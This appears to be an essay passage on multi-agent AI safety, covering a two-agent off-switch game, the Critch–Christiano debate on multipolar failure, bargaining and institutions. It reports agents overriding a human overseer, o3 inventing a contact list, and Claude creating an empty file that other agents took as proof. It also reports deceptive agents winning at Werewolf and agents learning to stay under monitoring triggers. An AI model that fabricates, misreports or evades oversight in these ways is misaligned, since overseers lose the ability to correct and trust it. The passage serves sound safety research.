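Agrawal and colleagues extended the game to two agents with one human overseer. Both agents choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off, and the overseer then decides for any agent that waited. The researchers asked whether corrigibility composes, meaning whether two agents that would each wait while the other was off will both wait when both are running.

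Agents will make the same choices together as they would alone if the effects of their actions simply add up. Suppose one agent's action is worth u₁ alone, another's is worth u₂ alone, and the two together are worth u₁ + u₂. The first agent's action then adds u₁ whatever the second agent does, so the first agent has no reason to choose differently. The same holds for any number of agents.

Human correction can fail when the agents' actions affect each other. In one of the paper's examples, each of two agents can run an advertising campaign for a firm, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 alone and the other to be worth −0.48, with σ = 1 for both beliefs and β = 1 for the manager. The limit for a single agent is 0.5, so each agent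 would wait if the other campaign were off. The table lists the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects. These differ because the agents hold different beliefs about the same profit.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
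| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 if it launched, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, and each agent expects less from it than from both waiting.

Agent 1 launches to stop the manager from running campaign 2 alone, which it expects would lose money. Once campaign 2 is running, adding campaign 1 changes the firm's profit by 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. The variance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the expected change is far above the limit of 0.32/2 = 0.16.

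An agent can stop waiting even when the value of two actions together differs only slightly from the sum of their separate values. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits when it is alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If running both actions adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, the agent expects its action to add 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure with several other ways of combining the two values, and regard it as the norm.

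How much this matters depends on the overseer. A manager with β = 1 approves a campaign worth 0.48 only 62% of the time, which is little better than chance. A manager with β = 0.4 approves it 77% of the time, and neither agent would then launch just because the other had. If the manager never made mistakes, no agent could do better than wait.

The model also assumes that the agents know each other's beliefs, can override the manager and can't communicate. In the example, a promise to wait would not be enough, because agent 1 would still gain slightly by breaking it. But the firm could give each campaign a separate budget, so that their combined effect was closer to the sum of their separate effects, or use launch software that doesn't work without the manager's approval. The model has no hostile agents. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and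 Bishop (2025) had earlier studied an agent that defends against an adversary, and worked out what the agent must believe about the game and the human's rationality to ask for supervision.

### When correction fails or changes nothing

Correction can fail even when no agent tries to avoid it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A person eventually had to end the search.

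Asking too often also causes trouble because, as Reid and colleagues point out, people who face a stream of approval requests start to approve them by reflex. In the off-switch game, reflexive approval raises β, which makes an agent less willing to wait. One suggested remedy is to insert known errors among the requests and measure how many the reviewers catch. Review by other agents has not proved a reliable substitute, since the software teams studied by Shen and colleagues had a review step and still produced less ethical programs than single agents.

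When agents serve different people, correction may not help even if it works perfectly. In the shoe release, Ana could order her assistant to stop flooding the site, but if Ben's assistant carried on, she would get 0 instead of 1. She needs an agreement with Ben because she controls only her own assistant.

### Critch and Christiano on whether alignment is enough

If both assistants could make a binding commitment to queue, each buyer would get 3 instead of 1. Assistants that serve Ana and Ben well would have a reason to make this deal. So perhaps it is enough to align each agent with its own principal and let the agents bargain with each other.

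In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the researcher Andrew Critch argued that human correction and bargaining between agents are not enough to make up for flawed objectives. A robust agent-agnostic process, such as a war or an economy, continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. In Critch's main story, companies hand their management over to AI systems. The most automated companies make deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out without any one person or machine being the cause.

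Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this could happen only if the individual systems were badly misaligned. An aligned company would automate and trade just as fast, but it would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If drinking water were running out, its AI chief executive would warn the board and try to secure some.

Critch answered that the boards themselves would give up control. In his scenario, regular board meetings slow a company down, so each board tells its AI executive to act without them, while wishing that every other board would stop. Each executive follows its instructions throughout. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

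Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This matters only if small errors build up and nobody corrects them. Christiano considers a system misaligned if it knowingly lets its principal down, whatever pressure it is under. Sourbut and colleagues avoid this disagreement in their theorem by counting losses from wrong objectives separately from losses from poor cooperation.

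They also disagreed about how much it would cost to keep human values in a competitive world. Christiano thought it would cost very little, estimating that someone who saved 95% of their income while the average was 99% would lose only about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third. But the loss is this small only if people save almost everything. At a savings rate of 25%, roughly the global figure at the time, a person's wealth would grow only tenfold while that of a rival who saved everything grew 10,000-fold. Christiano answered that keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a tiny part of such a large economy.

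Critch was more worried about the early years, when a culture that cared less about human values might gain a small lead and others might feel forced to copy that culture. He put the chance of a race to the bottom ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more. Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, thought that aligned advisers would remove most of the risk, because a few governments hold most of the power needed to stop such a race and their advisers would warn leaders that they would die too.

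Christiano and Shulman seem to have the stronger argument about extinction, because it is hard to see why faithful advisers would stay silent. But smaller losses can happen even when advisers speak up. In the shoe release, each assistant could tell its buyer exactly what was about to happen, and both buyers would still do badly unless something held the assistants to a deal. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

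### How faithful agents can miss a deal

Bargaining can break down even when both agents serve their principals as well as they can, because each side knows something the other does not. Suppose Ana's assistant wants to buy her a pair of shoes that cost the shop €50, and the shop's agent knows only that her spending limit is equally likely to be €60 or €100. If the agent asks for €60, it always sells and makes €10. If it asks for €100, it sells half the time and makes €25 on average. It therefore asks for €100 and half the time loses the sale, although any price between €50 and €60 would have suited both sides. Ana's assistant could say that her limit is €60, but the shop's agent can't rely on this, because the assistant would have a reason to say so even if her limit were €100.

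Jesse Clifton and colleagues, who study conflict between AI systems, consider a worse outcome, in which agents start a conflict that their own principals, on reflection, would not have endorsed when they deployed the agents. The researchers assume intent alignment, meaning that each agent is trying to do what its principal wants. Such a conflict then requires two failures. First, the agents must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their principals would want in a dispute. Second, consulting the principals must fail to prevent the conflict.

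A war scenario from the debate over Critch's essay shows how bargaining and human correction could both fail. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are good at most things but bad at bargaining. The systems honestly advise that a threat to retaliate automatically will keep the peace, and the leaders agree. Something then triggers the retaliation, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman objected that a system powerful enough to be given such control should be able to forecast the danger. The reply was that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well in other fields.

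Agents can also misjudge what their principals want in an ordinary dispute, as the Mythos 5 agents may have done when they used a performance test to settle one.

If aligned assistants are coming, they could do much of the research on cooperation, so doing it now may be a waste. Clifton and colleagues largely accept this and recommend focusing on work that can't wait, such as stopping early systems from making irreversible commitments. They also argue that some precautions would help even if alignment failed. For example, if developers train several systems together and keep whichever scores highest, a system can win by lowering the others' scores, so training may produce agents whose goals include harming their rivals. Developers can avoid selecting systems this way without knowing exactly what goals the systems will learn.

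Other agents can also make a nearly aligned agent less aligned. Akbir's *Why multi-agent safety is important* describes a hypothetical agent that learns by copying whoever seems most successful. It meets another agent that produces more energy but damages the environment, judges it close enough to its own standards, and copies it. The second agent may then copy the first, and each exchange can move both a little further from what their principals wanted.

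### One agent for each person

Having many agents also makes objectives easier to write in one way. A single system that serves a million people needs a rule for combining their preferences, and Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems show how much the choice of rule depends on moral judgement. If each person has their own assistant, nobody has to write that rule into an objective. Ana's assistant needs to know her shoe size and how much she minds waiting, and it can ask her. She can also notice its mistakes and correct them, which would be much harder if she shared one system with a million other users.

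Bargaining may avoid the need to put two people's utilities on one scale. In the example of Ana and Ben's shared delivery slot, morning was worth 10 to her and 4 to him, and evening was worth 6 to her and 9 to him. The mathematician John Nash's rule picks the option with the largest product of the two people's gains over having no deal. If no deal is worth 0 to both, morning scores 10 × 4 = 40 and evening scores 6 × 9 = 54, so they choose evening. Tripling all of Ana's utilities reversed the ranking by average utility, but here it triples both products, so they still choose evening.

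The result does depend on how well each person could do without a deal. If Ana can get a slot elsewhere that is worth 5 to her, morning scores (10 − 5) × 4 = 20 and evening scores (6 − 5) × 9 = 9, so she gets the morning. Her wishes are the same, but she now has less to lose if there is no deal. Bargaining therefore favours people who have good alternatives. People with no agent in the negotiation get nothing from it, like the customers of a cartel. Bargaining may also favour those who can pay for a better model. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better terms in negotiations with other agents.

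Giving each person their own agent makes objectives easier to write because bargaining power, rather than a written objective, determines how much each person's interests count. Whether that is fairer than a deliberately chosen rule depends on the rule and on how equal the bargainers are. Having separate agents also doesn't restore the values that a person's own instructions leave out.

### Rules, contracts and reputation

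People usually back up bargaining with laws, contracts and reputations, which can make cooperation worthwhile without changing what anybody wants. Suppose the shoe shop imposes a fine that lowers a buyer's utility by 3 if their assistant floods the site. Flooding while the other assistant queues now gives a buyer 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from queuing. Flooding while the other floods gives 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from queuing. Both assistants therefore queue, and each buyer gets 3. If the shop catches only one flooder in four, the fine has to be more than 8 to have the same effect.

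A fine works only on an agent whose objective takes it into account. An assistant told only to buy the cheapest pair compares prices and might ignore the fine. Institutions of this kind can make up for conflicting objectives, but only if each agent looks after its own principal reasonably well.

Which institutions are available depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements.

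| | One operator | Several operators with agreed rules | No shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The operator | A contract or a platform | Nobody, though agents may follow voluntary standards |
| Who can stop every agent | The operator | The platform, within its own system | Nobody |
| How agents know whom to trust | The operator knows them all | Shared identities and records | Reputation, which is easy to fake |
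| How to test the whole system | In a sandbox | Jointly, if the operators agree | Only against simulated strangers |

A single operator can make all its agents exchange information through fixed forms instead of free text. In an invented example from the report, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request on in a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the agent would have seen that the departure airport was blank and asked about it. However, a form reveals only the omissions that its designer anticipated.

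A common form isn't enough between companies unless both sides read it the same way. A buyer's agent that orders a quantity of 18 for 03-07-2026 may mean 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, while the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. An agreement can define such terms and say who settles disputes. It can also give agents a way to make binding promises, which the shoe buyers lacked, or to prove one fact without revealing others. In the haggling example, if Ana's assistant could prove that her limit was €60, the shop would sell to her at €60 and charge €100 when it saw no proof. The shop would then make a sale every time and earn €30 on average instead of €25.

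Shared resources need enforced rules, because an operator whose agents hold back loses out to operators whose agents don't. Platforms can set quotas, charge for use, or install circuit breakers that slow or pause all the agents when total use gets too high. Reid and colleagues advise keeping a circuit breaker's trigger secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below it. A rule is also a written specification, so agents can exploit what it leaves out.

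Reputation is hardest to maintain in open environments, where it is most needed. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name, or register many identities that praise one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human principals. Language models that summarise reports about other agents also tend to give praise too much weight. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no reputation system in use that solved either problem. Even when records are accurate, an agent can behave well until the stakes are high enough and then cheat.

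Akbir doubts that any of the usual remedies is complete. Impartial bodies tend to be set up only after the damage is done, as happened with nuclear treaties, and they leave strong incentives to cheat. Agents trained to be altruistic are easy to exploit, and their principals have to agree to the training. An agent can instead reward cooperation and punish cheating, as in the tit-for-tat strategy, but more advanced versions of this strategy work only if the agent knows how the other agent learns.

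### What researchers have tested

Most of the experiments that Reid and colleagues cite show failures rather than successful remedies. Agents in simulations exhausted shared resources, bargained in bad faith and kept prices high. In a version of Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reid and colleagues list many controls that could in principle help, and leave each organisation to decide which are worth the cost.

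Some of the parts are already in commercial use. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a payment system in Australia that lets a shop and both banks see that an agent made a purchase, which is a first step towards holding somebody responsible for the purchase.

The strongest evidence that rules can work comes from human communities. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can look after shared resources for a long time if they have monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated offences. Each of these could work less well on AI agents, because agents can act faster than a monitor can respond, can change identity, and have no job or standing in the community to lose. Their owners do have something to lose, so penalties may still work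 wherever somebody can trace an agent to its owner.
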